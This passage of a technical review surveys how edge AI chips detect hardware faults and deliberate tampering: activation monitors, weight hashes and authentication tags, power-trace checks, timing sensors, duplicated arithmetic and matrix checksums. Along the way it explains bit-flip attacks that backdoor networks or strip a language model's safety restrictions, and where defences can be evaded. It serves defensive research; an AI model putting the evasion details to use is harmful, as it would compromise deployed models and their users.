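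Sateesan and Dushku also tested the monitor on 15 kinds of image damage, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. At the highest severity, it flagged 76.2% of images with altered contrast, but only 15.3% of those with fog and 5.7% of those with changed brightness. For most other kinds, including blur, the rate was below 2.3%. Altered contrast is easy to detect because it directly changes the standard deviation of the pixels, which is one of the eight measurements. Blur and noise are harder to detect because they change many measurements slightly.

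These misses could have come from the range rule or from the measurements. To find out which, Sateesan and Dushku gave the same eight measurements to a more elaborate detector, based on the Mahalanobis distance:

*D*² = (*v* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*v* − *μ*)

Here *v* is the list of measurements and *μ* is the average of *v* for the answer the network gave. The matrix Σ describes how much the measurements normally vary and which of them rise and fall together, so *D* is large for an unusual combination even if each value is normal on its own.

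This detector did no better than TERMon. It flagged 66.4% of inferences by a badly damaged network, almost the same as TERMon, but only 4.9% of house numbers (TERMon flagged 13.6%) and 2.5% of PGD images. Adding 224 more measurements, the average activations of individual channels (groups of units that respond to the same pattern), raised the rate for house numbers only to 5.4%. The main problem therefore seems to be that these measurements are too similar for ordinary and unfamiliar images. Some ordinary images are hard to classify, and the network's uncertainty is about as high for them as for house numbers.

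### Lessons from the designs that failed

The hard pictures are also why output entropy caught only 2.8% of house numbers at a 1% false-positive rate, even though its area under the ROC curve was 0.836.

Suppose, for example, that 90 of 100 ordinary images have an entropy score of 1, the other ten have a score of 9, and every unfamiliar image has a score of 5. An unfamiliar image then scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 90% of the time, so the area under the curve is 0.90. But a monitor that may flag only one ordinary image in 100 has to set its threshold at 9 or above, so it catches no unfamiliar images. This happens because a strict threshold depends on the few ordinary images with the highest scores, while the area under the curve reflects all of them.

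More measurements can make a detector worse. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 66.4% of the damaged network's inferences when it used the eight measurements, but only 1.3% when it used 128 channel averages from the last convolutional (pattern-detecting) layer. Most of those averages had barely changed, and their normal variation hid the few that had changed.

Adding up the deviations causes a similar problem. The standard deviation of the pixels, used alone, caught 82.4% of images with severely altered contrast. The Mahalanobis detector, which combines all eight measurements, caught 27.6%, and a method that counted differing bits across the whole code caught 0.1%. TERMon therefore checks each measurement separately, so one extreme value is enough to raise a flag.

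Several ways of encoding the measurements also failed:

- **Random projections.** An early version turned the measurements into a short code that preserved their proportions but not their size. A fault that made everything larger could therefore go unnoticed. This version flagged 0.27% of house numbers, fewer than the 0.71% of ordinary images it flagged.
- **Short codes with a tolerance.** Another version used 24-bit codes and accepted any code that differed from a stored normal one in at most ten bits. That tolerance covers 27% of all possible codes around a single stored one, and the design stored five.
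- **Badly placed thresholds.** Fifteen thresholds spread evenly through the ordinary data all fell inside the normal ranges, so the monitor accepted everything. Thresholds at equal numerical steps cut the detection rate for one harmful weight change from 66.6% to 2.0%. TERMon avoids both problems by using the limits of the ranges as its thresholds.

### How far the TERMon results reach

Sateesan and Dushku tested one small network, with about 600,000 weights and five layers, on 32-by-32-pixel images. Larger networks have more layers in which a fault could change the answer without affecting the eight measurements.

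Many edge devices use 8-bit integer weights. With these, 500 random flips hardly affected the network's accuracy, so Sateesan and Dushku had too few harmful cases to test the monitor. An attacker would choose the bits deliberately. Rahaman and colleagues cite an attack on a network with low-precision weights in which 13 well-chosen flips, among 93 million bits, reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Such an attack changes each weight far less than an exponent flip in a floating-point weight does, so it might leave the largest activation within its range.

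Rahaman and colleagues' own monitor, BARE-AI, covers more of these cases. It records statistics for every layer, including how far the activations have turned away from a stored normal profile:

1 − cos(*A*(normal), *A*(new))

This is 0 when the two lists of activations have the same proportions and grows as the proportions diverge. A trained classifier combines the statistics. The tests included 8-bit integer weights and both chosen and random flips. Detection accuracy on language models was between 74% and 95%, which isn't directly comparable with TERMon's detection rates.

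TERMon's hardware is also incomplete, because software still computes the eight measurements. The three output measurements would be the hardest to move into a circuit, since probabilities and entropy involve exponentials and logarithms. The tests did not cover errors in the arithmetic units, which would also change activations. A later section describes designs that limit the harm from such errors by clipping extreme activations.

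### Can activations show what went wrong?

TERMon's alarm doesn't identify the cause. In *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing* (2026), Esposito, Magliano and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Turin tried to distinguish causes by training a classifier to label activations as normal, affected by a hardware fault, or produced by an adversarial input.

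One study examined split computing, in which an edge device runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. The device compresses the activations into a small number of channels before sending them. The classifier that detects attacks runs on the server and reads these compressed activations, so the device needs no extra circuit, but an attack can't be detected until the data reach the server.

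Esposito and colleagues simulated faults and attacks in software on the image network ResNet-50. They simulated faults by corrupting between 0.4% and 10% of a layer's values in patterns that imitate a defective GPU computing unit, and attacks by altering the image in small steps until the server's answer changed. They tested each version of the classifier on about 250 examples per group.

With three channels, the version they recommend, the results were:

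| True cause | Labelled normal | Labelled fault | Labelled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.6% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Fault | 1.3% | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| Attack | 2.0% | 0.03% | 98.0% |

Esposito and colleagues summarise this as an F1 score of 97.84%. F1 combines the share of real cases that a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right. The percentages in the table give a slightly lower average F1, about 96.8%. The classifier increased the number of operations per inference by 31%.

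Labelling 4.4% of normal data as attacks would cause too many false alarms in constant use. With nine channels the rate fell to 0.4%, but that is one error in about 250 normal examples. The results for twelve channels contain a mistake, because the three percentages for attacks add up to 91% instead of 100%.

The faults may have been unrealistically easy to recognise. In the three-channel data, normal activations had a standard deviation of 0.70, but faulty ones had only 0.11. A fault that corrupts at most a tenth of a layer's values should leave most of the ordinary variation in place, even if the errors spread in later layers. By the study's measure, the faulty data were also much closer to the average normal example than the normal data were.

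The way the data were prepared could explain this. Esposito and colleagues say they processed the three groups separately and rescaled the values as part of that processing. If they calculated a separate scale for each group, a few enormous faulty values would have squeezed the others in their group towards zero, and the classifier could then recognise faults by scale alone. A working system couldn't rescale this way, because nobody knows in advance which group an example belongs to. Rescaling all the data with a scale calculated only from normal data would show whether the result holds.

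The attack leaves a detectable sign because each step changes the image in the direction that increases the overall size of the activations. Attacked data had a slightly larger spread than normal data, 0.74 compared with 0.70. An attack designed only to cause a wrong answer might not leave this sign, and the study didn't test the classifier on attacks it wasn't trained on.

If the labels were reliable, they would help an operator choose a response. Esposito and colleagues suggest that a device with a suspected fault should test itself and log the event for maintenance. For a suspected adversarial input, they suggest that the system reject it or give it less weight. The wrong response could leave a harmful problem in place, since rejecting images won't repair a failing chip and a self-test won't stop the system from misreading a road sign with a sticker on it.

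Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not show whether a fault was deliberate. Someone who flips bits in the weights with Rowhammer or disturbs the supply voltage also causes a hardware fault, and the classifier would probably label it as one. An operator who treated every such label as ordinary wear might replace the device and leave the attacker free to try again.

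## How can a chip tell that its model has been altered?

A chip can detect an altered model by computing a short value from the stored weights and comparing it with the value for the intact model. This is easier than detecting adversarial inputs because the weights of a deployed model should stay exactly the same until the next update, so an intact model always passes an exact check. Activations, counts and power traces change with every image, so a monitor that uses them has to allow for normal variation.

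The chip can check the model when loading it, each time the accelerator fetches weights from memory, or at intervals while the model is in use.

### Loading: secure boot and attestation

Secure boot is a chain of checks that starts with code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. This code verifies the manufacturer's signature on the first program it loads, that program verifies the next one, and so on until the last one verifies the model file. To sign the model, the manufacturer computes a cryptographic hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. The device recomputes the hash and uses the matching public key to confirm that the manufacturer signed the same value. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with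 the same hash.

Remote attestation lets the owner confirm what the device loaded. The device signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip, then sends the signed hash to the owner. The signed message includes a random number the owner has just chosen, so an intruder can't pass off an old message as new.

Qi, Jiang and colleagues (*SILK*, 2026) point out that authenticating a model at load time does not guarantee its integrity during inference. After loading, the weights usually sit in DRAM outside the chip, where Rowhammer or an intruder with enough privileges can change them. Suppose a camera verifies its model at 8:00 and an attacker flips a bit in the weights at 8:05. An attestation at 9:00 will still report the original hash if the device sends the value it stored at start-up instead of rehashing the weights.

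Stacking the memory in the same package as the processor removes the exposed wires between them. Lee and colleagues note that some security analyses therefore treat such memory as trusted. Stacking alone does not stop bits from flipping inside the memory.

### What error-correcting memory can repair

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits with each word of data. A common type adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which lets it correct one wrong bit or detect two. This works because any two valid 72-bit words differ in at least four places:

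- **One flip:** The stored word is one step from the original and at least three from any other valid word, so the memory controller can restore it.
- **Two flips:** The word may be equally close to several valid words, so the controller can only report an error.
- **Three flips:** The word may be one step from a wrong valid word. The controller may then "correct" it to that word without any warning.

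*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack called ECCploit that used Rowhammer to get past ECC, and a field study of DDR4 memory in which codes of this type were inadequate for a substantial share of faults.

ECC does not protect against software that changes the weights through ordinary memory writes. The memory controller computes new check bits for whatever it stores, so the check bits match the altered weights.

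### RADAR: sums of scattered weights

Researchers have designed checks with less overhead by targeting the attacks they expect. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) studied the progressive bit-flip attack, which uses gradients to find the most damaging bit, flips it, and repeats. In 100 simulated attacks of ten flips each on an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a standard image network, 91% of the flips hit a weight's most significant bit.

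RADAR divides each layer's weights into groups and adds up the weights in each group as they arrive from DRAM. From the sum *M* it computes two bits:

*S*₁ = ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2 and *S*₂ = ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2

The symbols ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one. The chip compares the two bits with a signature in secure on-chip memory. A group of four weights shows how this works:

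| Top bits flipped | Weights | Sum | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, −3, 12, 7 | 21 | 00 |
| 5 | −123, −3, 12, 7 | −107 | 11 |
| 5 and 12 | −123, −3, −116, 7 | −235 | 10 |
| 5 and −3 | −123, 125, 12, 7 | 21 | 00 |

Flipping the top bit of one weight changes the sum by 128, so it always changes the second bit of the signature. Two such flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which changes the first bit. The flips in the last row go undetected because one weight falls by 128 and the other rises by 128, leaving the sum unchanged.

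RADAR makes cancelling flips harder to plan in two ways. It builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer, at a secret spacing, so an attacker doesn't know which weights share a group. It also uses a secret key to reverse the sign of some weights before adding them. If the key reverses only the −3 in the example, the intact sum is 27, with signature 00. After the two flips in the last row, the sum is −229 and the signature is 10, so the chip detects the change. A different key could make those flips cancel again, but an attacker who doesn't know the key has only an even chance of choosing a pair that cancels.

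In the ResNet-18 tests, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of every 10 flips. Detecting one flip is enough to reveal an attack, so the chance of missing a whole attack is much smaller than 4%.

To repair the model, RADAR sets every weight in a flagged group to zero. This works fairly well because most weights are already close to zero. Ten bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, and the repair raised it to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights or 60.7% with groups of 512. The paper's abstract reports a recovered accuracy above 69%, which its detailed results don't support.

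The two-bit signature often misses changes below the top bit. Flipping the second-highest bit of the 5 in the example gives 69 and a sum of 85, which has the same signature as the original sum. An attacker limited to such bits needed about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to a smaller network. Li and colleagues propose adding a third signature bit to catch these changes.

### Why the check needs a secret

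If a random change is equally likely to produce any *b*-bit check value, the chance that it escapes is

*P*(escape) = 2⁻ᵇ

A random change to one block of the model has a 2⁻ᵇ chance of escaping a *b*-bit check, which is 1 in 256 for an 8-bit check and about 1 in 4.3 billion for a 32-bit one. If random changes affect *k* separately checked blocks, the chance that all of them escape is 2⁻ᵇᵏ.

Repeating the same check doesn't improve these odds, because an altered block that passes once will pass every time as long as the weights and the key stay the same. An activation monitor such as TERMon, by contrast, gets new evidence from each image.

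The formula also assumes that the attacker isn't choosing changes to pass the check. An attacker who can compute an 8-bit check can try changes on their own computer and will find one that passes after about 256 attempts. Ordinary checksums such as the cyclic redundancy check (CRC) are even weaker, because their simple structure lets the attacker calculate which extra bits to flip. If the check uses a secret key, the attacker has to test each guess on the device, where every failure can raise an alarm.

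A long cryptographic hash doesn't need a key if an intruder can't change its reference value. But if the reference is stored in the same DRAM as the weights, an intruder can replace both.

### Authenticating weights as they arrive

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that a chip computes from a block of data and a secret key. If compromised software rewrites the block but can't use the key, the block won't have a valid tag. An error-correcting code (ECC) wouldn't reveal such a change.

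The tag also has to depend on where the block belongs and which version of the model it comes from. Otherwise an attacker could swap two genuine blocks or restore an old one. Some designs save space by XORing all of a layer's tags into one, but XOR gives the same result in any order. As *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) explains, an attacker can then rearrange the blocks without changing the combined tag.

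Smaller blocks need more tags, which add memory traffic, but larger blocks make the accelerator wait longer because it can't safely use any part of a block until the whole block arrives. SILK, a design by Qi and colleagues, reduces both the traffic and the wait for language models with 4-bit weights by hiding the checks inside the weights.

SILK divides the weights into units of 512. For each unit, a secret key determines 36 conditions on the lowest bits of the weights. Each condition specifies whether a secret selection of those bits must contain an odd or even number of 1s. Many combinations of low bits satisfy all 36 conditions. The software that prepares the model chooses one that does little harm to accuracy, then adjusts later weights to compensate.

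Hiding a check this way changes the data the check is supposed to protect. SILK avoids this problem by leaving a unit's lowest bits out of the calculation that sets that unit's conditions and including them in the calculation for the next unit. A change to one unit therefore also disrupts the checks that follow. After every 32 units, a separate 128-bit tag covers the whole sequence.

In its fastest setting, the accelerator starts computing with a unit once that unit and the next have passed their checks, but it holds its results on the chip until the final tag matches. The device locks the key after 64 failed attempts, which limits an attacker's chance of getting altered weights into the computation to about 1 in a billion. The chance of getting a result computed from them off the chip is about 2⁻¹²².

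Qi and colleagues simulated the circuit reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The circuit added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a conventional design with separate tags. Across the 4-bit models they tested, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.4% on average. On TinyLlama, checks in fixed positions raised perplexity by 29.5%, while SILK, which chooses the bits carefully, raised it by 0.07%. SILK also protects activations that the chip stores in outside memory, but it does not defend against physical attacks or a harmful model that the owner has authorised.

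*SANAI* (2026) hides error-correcting bits in the weights, so the chip can repair flipped bits as well as detect them. It uses a secret key to spread the bits through the model, which makes it harder for an attacker to flip enough bits in one place to defeat the correction. The design corrects flips from targeted attacks and flips in the sign bit, needs no extra memory, and adds 0.41% to the chip's area.

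Other designs check a job only once, before it starts. *WADJET* (2026) describes an FPGA circuit that does this. Starting a job takes about 13 microseconds with the check and 3 without it, regardless of data size. Since the time doesn't grow with the data, the check can't be reading all the weights, so it can't replace tags on the weights themselves.

### Compressed models have more to protect

Low-precision models also store scale factors, which convert small integers back into approximate weights. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) notes that corrupting one scale factor can change a whole group of weights, and that existing protection for critical weight bits is insufficient against this attack. A check that covers only the integers would miss a corrupted scale factor.

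Some newer formats store a seed, a short number from which the chip regenerates many others. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the effect of one flipped bit on part of Llama-3-8B across formats. The flip changed one weight in the uncompressed model, 70 in AWQ, a common 4-bit format, and 8 in SeedLM, a seed-based format. In simulations of two other seed-based formats, it affected 7.3 million weights in one and 16.8 million in the other, nearly every weight in that part of the model. An exact check would have to cover the seeds and scale factors as well.

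### HASHTAG: repeated hashing during use

Hashing the whole model repeatedly can take too long for a small device. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, reduced the work by hashing only the layers that an attacker is most likely to target. They rate each weight *p* by

*S*(*p*) ∝ (*p* × ∂*L*/∂*p*)²

which estimates how much the loss *L* would change if the weight's sign were reversed. A layer's score is the average for its five most sensitive weights.

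For each chosen layer, the device computes an 8-bit Pearson hash. It starts with a table *T* that contains the numbers 0 to 255 in random order, then processes the weights *x*ᵢ one at a time:

*h*ᵢ = *T*[*h*ᵢ₋₁ XOR *x*ᵢ]

Changing one weight always changes the final hash. The altered weight selects a different table entry, and because no two entries are the same, the hash differs at that step and at every later one. If several weights change, a later change can cancel an earlier one, with probability 1 in 256. The user keeps the order of the weights secret, so an attacker who knows the table still can't calculate which changes would cancel.

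Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran the progressive bit-flip attack 50 times on each of six image networks. HASHTAG hashed between one and five layers and detected every altered model, with no false alarms. *AccHashtag*, a later version, adds a dedicated FPGA circuit that computes the hashes while the network runs.

The perfect detection rate applies to an attack that wasn't designed to evade the defence. HASHTAG hashed five of the 53 layers in MobileNetV2, the network with the most layers. In the paper's threat model, the attacker knows which layers are hashed, but the tested attack didn't avoid them. Flips confined to the other 48 layers would leave every hash unchanged, although the attacker might need more flips to do the same damage. Hashing every layer would cover these flips too, but would take more computation.

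### Testing a language model with a fixed prompt

LM-Fix, a method from Tahmasivand and colleagues, checks a model without reading its weights separately. It runs the model on a fixed test prompt and compares the numbers in the final layer with a stored copy. An intact model should reproduce them exactly, so any difference reveals a fault. The test can run every few minutes, or after each user's prompt and before the device delivers the answer.

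LM-Fix was tested on ten language models with 1 to 30 billion weights by flipping one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model. With a 200-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one), it detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips and added 1% to 7.7% to the running time. With a one-token prompt it detected only 8% to 48%, because a shorter prompt gives a small change fewer chances to affect the result.

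Most of the missed flips were in the low-order bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. A test prompt could also miss a more serious change. *Rotated Robustness* cites an attack called TrojBits that alters a language model's word embeddings, the stored lists of numbers that represent words. If the test prompt doesn't contain the altered word, the test result may stay the same.

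On one model, LM-Fix also detected every instance of two published attacks that use 5 to 25 bit flips to remove a language model's safety restrictions. These attacks weren't designed to evade the test, and all the experiments ran on a server with a data-centre GPU.

LM-Fix can repair the weights without reloading the model. It first clears the cache and repeats the test, in case only the cache was faulty. Then it compares each layer with stored results, narrows the fault down to particular rows and columns, and solves a set of equations for the original values. The stored data take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory and let LM-Fix restore up to 50 weights per layer. Repair is harder without such a reference, because *BitFlipScope* (2025) could then trace corruption only to one block of a language model, not to a layer or a bit.

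### MichScan: looking for model changes in power traces

A customer with a sealed model can't hash its weights. *MichScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) instead measures the chip's power draw while the model processes a fixed test input. Because MichScan can repeat the same input, it avoids a major source of normal variation that affects Paul and Zuzak's later method, AdvScan, which has to compare different inputs.

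As in AdvScan, the user filters traces of the intact model (MichScan uses 500) and correlates them with one trace chosen as a template. To check the model each time, the device runs the test input several more times and correlates the new traces with the same template. A Mann–Whitney test then ranks the old and new correlations together and measures whether the new ones cluster towards one end. MichScan reports an altered model if the p-value is below 0.00001.

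Paul and Zuzak tested four small networks on a microcontroller. They altered each one in three ways: installing a backdoor, retraining the last layer on wrong labels, and flipping bits to change four weights. With five new traces per check, MichScan detected all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms in 400 checks of intact ones.

With three traces, the test detected between 9% and 84% of the altered models and wrongly flagged between 26% and 77% of the intact ones. A valid test with fewer traces should miss more attacks, but at this threshold it should still flag no more than about one intact model in 100,000. The p-value therefore can't be relied on to indicate the real false-positive rate. Zero false alarms in 400 checks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, which would be one false alarm every five or six days for a device that checks itself hourly.

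Paul and Zuzak centred MichScan's filter on 225 kHz, where they found the only clear peak in the chip's power signal. For AdvScan, they used a peak at 26.25 MHz on the same type of chip, so it is unclear what either peak represents. Like AdvScan, MichScan needs recalibration and cannot identify the cause of an unusual trace.

### Exact or behavioural checks

An exact integrity check flags any change in the data it covers, except in the unlikely case that the altered data produces the same check value as the original. A behavioural monitor, such as TERMon, flags a change only if it disturbs how the network processes the inputs it receives.

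| What has happened | Exact check of all weights | Behavioural monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless bit flip | Flags it | Usually ignores it |
| A flip that ruins the answers | Flags it | Usually flags it |
| A dormant backdoor | Flags it | May miss it |
| A fault in the arithmetic | Misses it | May flag it |
| A model already altered before calibration | Misses it | Usually misses it |

Behavioural checks make the most sense when bit flips are mainly accidental and reloading the model is slow, as on the satellite that Sateesan and Dushku describe. Reloading can also be slow on the ground, because some edge devices have no local backup of the model and depend on an unreliable network connection.

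This argument is weaker when the chip can repair the damage itself. ECC, SANAI and LM-Fix can restore weights without downloading the model again, so detecting a harmless flip needn't cause a long interruption. A device could also record the change and wait for a convenient time to reload.

Waiting for accuracy to drop is risky if the change could be deliberate. The Targeted Bit Trojan attack flips bits in a network's weights to install a backdoor, leaving its accuracy on ordinary images intact. On ResNet-18, flipping 84 of the 88 million weight bits was enough to make the network assign 92% of test images containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

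A behavioural monitor may detect nothing unusual until the backdoor's trigger appears, and then, as with an adversarial input, it may have only one inference in which to detect the attack. An exact check can find the altered weights before then. If a model fails an integrity check on a device that an attacker might target, such as a door lock with face recognition, its normal behaviour is therefore not a good reason to keep using it.

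## How are faults caught while the chip is computing?

A chip can catch a fault by sensing the disturbance that causes it, such as a dip in the supply voltage, or by checking the results of its arithmetic. A sensor can react within one clock cycle, but only to the kinds of disturbance it measures. Arithmetic checks don't depend on the cause, but they take extra time or chip area, and some miss small errors.

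### Faults that a weight check misses

Even when the stored weights are intact, a fault may corrupt an activation in on-chip memory, a partial sum in a register or a single multiplication. It may also hit the control logic, which determines what the accelerator does next. For example, if a glitch makes the accelerator skip the command that fetches new activations, it will process the old ones, and every weight will still pass its check. Sateesan and Dushku exclude all of these faults from TERMon's threat model.

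*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes a proton-beam test of a Google TPU, a data-centre accelerator. Some results were wrong even though the memory reported no uncorrectable errors. The paper attributes most of the observed errors to the logic and on-chip memory, which checks on the main memory don't cover.

Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, ran a similar test on an FPGA accelerator with no fault protection. In one batch of 100 images, it classified the first 61 correctly and labeled the other 39 "bird", although none of the images showed a bird. The program kept running at its normal speed. The system log, a test of 0.5% of the memory and two power readings per batch showed nothing unusual. Memon and colleagues could not identify which part had failed.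 Beam tests are more realistic than simulations, but they reveal little about how a fault spreads inside an accelerator, as *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) points out.

Deliberate faults can also occur without triggering an error message. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) aimed electromagnetic pulses at a commercial USB accelerator for edge devices. At one sensitive spot, between 18% and 31% of single pulses cut an image network's accuracy from over 70% to below 5%, with no error message. The damage lasted until the researchers reloaded the model. The pulses may have corrupted the weights, the compiled instructions or settings such as scale factors, so checking only the weights could miss the damage. Pulses fired while the device was idle with the model loaded did similar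 damage.

Another 12% to 40% of the pulses made the device hang or disconnect. A watchdog, a timer that restarts a device when it stops responding, catches those failures but not a wrong answer that arrives on time. To catch wrong answers, Kučerák and colleagues suggest having the device regularly classify a reference image whose correct answer is known. They didn't measure how well this works, but their results allow a rough estimate. In one type of failure, the damaged network still gave its usual answer for about 23% of images, so a single reference image would miss about that share of such failures. Three images would miss about 1%, if the results for each image were independent.

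### Sensing the disturbance

An attacker can also cause faults by heating or cooling a chip beyond its operating limits (*CHERI under Fault Injection*, 2026). Heat usually slows the logic, as a voltage dip does, so one timing sensor can detect heating, voltage dips and clock glitches.

*Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) describes a sensor built to detect injected timing faults. A clock signal normally stays high for a fixed part of each cycle, such as 2 nanoseconds at 250 MHz. The sensor tunes a chain of delay elements so that a signal takes the same time to pass through it, then compares that delay with the length of every clock pulse. A clock glitch changes the pulse length, while a voltage dip slows the chain. If the two times differ by more than a set tolerance, the sensor raises an alarm in the same clock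 cycle.

The researchers tested the sensor on a test chip that was not an AI accelerator. With a tolerance of up to 400 picoseconds, a pair of sensors caught all 12 types of clock glitch tested. The glitches were 500 picoseconds wide, and at a tolerance of 500 picoseconds or more, the sensors could no longer reliably detect eight of the types. In separate tests, the sensor caught voltage glitches as small as 120 millivolts lasting 9 nanoseconds, and a 60-millivolt ripple that imitated radio interference. It also reacted when a hot-air tool heated the chip from 25°C to 122°C at about 20°C per second.

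The sensor ignored a slow temperature change of 2°C per minute because it keeps retuning itself to follow ageing and the weather. This prevents false alarms, but an attacker who lowered the voltage slowly enough might push the logic past its timing limit while the sensor adjusted. Fixed limits on voltage and temperature would help to prevent such an attack.

Different attacks call for different sensors:

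| Sensor | What it measures | Reaction time | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | The supply voltage, or the delay that a dip causes | One clock cycle for delay-based designs | Shallow or very short dips |
| Clock | The length of each clock pulse | One clock cycle | Changes within the tolerance |
| Temperature | The temperature, or the slowing of the logic | Slower, because heat takes time to spread | Gradual drift; hot spots far from the sensor |
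| Light | Current that a laser generates in the silicon | Very short in principle, depending on the detecting circuit | A laser spot that falls between sensors |
| Electromagnetic probe | A change in an on-chip coil circuit when a probe comes near | Possibly before the first pulse | A probe that barely affects the coil |

Lasers can hit a very small area, so light sensors have to cover the chip densely. He and colleagues cite designs that increase the area of an encryption circuit by 28%, 20% and 3%. Their sensor takes up 1,500 square micrometres, small enough to place many copies around a chip. They did not test it against electromagnetic pulses, although they expect the pulses to affect it much as voltage glitches do. The time-to-digital converters used for power monitoring can also serve as voltage sensors.

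Lee and colleagues describe a detector that uses a small encryption circuit beside a neural-network accelerator. The circuit repeatedly encrypts and decrypts the same data, which should return to its original value after a fixed number of rounds. Any error during these rounds scrambles the data. The detector caught all 3 million clock glitches and all 100,000 electromagnetic glitches in its tests, and added 5.9% to the chip's area. It reacts more slowly than a timing sensor because it has to wait for the rounds to finish. A precisely aimed pulse could also hit the accelerator without affecting the encryption circuit.

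Harmless disturbances also set off these sensors, and some faults barely disturb the supply or clock. A particle can flip one bit in a register, and a manufacturing defect can make one multiplier give wrong results for certain numbers. Catching those faults requires checking the computation itself.

### Computing everything twice

The most direct check is to perform each calculation twice and compare the results. The second run can reuse the same circuit, which takes more time, or use a separate one, which takes more chip area.

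*RedMulE-FT* (Wiese, Item and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the extra area by using circuits the accelerator already has. The accelerator multiplies matrices with 12 parallel rows of arithmetic units. In its protected mode, neighbouring rows do the same work, which halves the speed, and a comparator checks that their results agree. All rows receive the same weights, so a weight corrupted on the way would produce the same wrong result in both copies. Each weight therefore carries a parity bit, which reveals any odd number of flipped bits. If a check fails, the accelerator stops, alerts the host and can repeat the whole multiplication.

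The researchers simulated one million random single faults in each of three versions:

| Version | Extra area | Faults that led to a wrong result or a hang |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 7.08% |
| Duplicated arithmetic | 2.3% | 0.65% |
| Duplicated arithmetic and control logic | 25.2% | None |

Control logic accounts for most of the extra area because this accelerator is small, and the share would be lower in a larger one. The fully protected version repeated the calculation after 12.6% of the faults. Faults caused errors less often than that in the unprotected version, so some of the repeats were probably unnecessary. The simulation left out the wiring that distributes the clock and reset signals, where one fault can affect many circuits at once.

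Processors use a similar method called lockstep, in which two cores run the same program. *SYNFI* (2022) describes the version in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. The second core receives the same inputs slightly later, and a circuit compares its outputs with delayed copies of the first core's outputs. Because of the delay, a single glitch hits the two cores at different points in the program and is unlikely to cause the same error in both. On an edge device, lockstep could protect the host processor that sends commands to the accelerator, but it wouldn't check the accelerator's arithmetic.

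### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, and a chip can check a matrix product without repeating it. Suppose a layer multiplies a matrix of activations *A* by a matrix of weights *B*:

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], *AB* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The columns of the product add up to 62 and 72. The chip can work out these sums separately by adding the columns of *A*, which gives [4, 6], and multiplying the result by *B*:

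4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

If a fault changes the 43 to 47, the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, and the chip detects the error.

Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) explain in *V-ABFT* how to locate an error with a second sum, in which each entry is multiplied by its position in the column. In the first column, the correct weighted sum is 1 × 19 + 2 × 43 = 105. The fault turns the 43 into 47, which raises the weighted sum by 8, to 113, and the ordinary sum by 4. Since 8 / 4 = 2, the error is in the second row, and subtracting 4 from the 47 restores the right value. This works only if the column contains a single error.

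The check adds proportionally less arithmetic as the matrices grow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications and almost as many additions, while the ordinary column check takes about one million multiplications and three million additions. For the 2-by-2 example, the check takes almost as much arithmetic as repeating the multiplication.

The chip can check the rows of the product in the same way, using the row sums of *B*, which are 11 and 15. This also catches altered weights if the chip stored those sums while the weights were intact, because a later change to a weight will cause a mismatch. If the chip recalculates the sums from the altered weights, both sides of the check will contain the same error and match.

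Activations have a similar weak point. If a fault corrupts an activation after one layer's check and before the next layer reads it, the next check will pass. The basic method also skips steps that aren't matrix products, such as ReLU. Attention, a step in language models, multiplies three matrices and applies another operation, softmax, between the multiplications. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents a single checksum that covers the whole step. It added 5.3% to the hardware's area and less than 1.9% to its energy use.

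### Allowing for rounding

On a chip that uses integers, the two sums should match exactly, so any difference reveals a fault. The check suits the many edge accelerators that use 8-bit weights, as long as it runs before the chip rounds the results back to 8 bits.

Floating-point sums can differ without any fault, because the chip rounds after each step and the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the chip first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A floating-point check therefore needs a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance go unnoticed.

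Gao and colleagues calculate a tolerance for each row of the product from the numbers being multiplied. When the values in both matrices average about zero, their formula reduces to

*T* = 2.5 × *e* × √*N* × *σ*(*A*) × √(Σ *σ*ₖ²)

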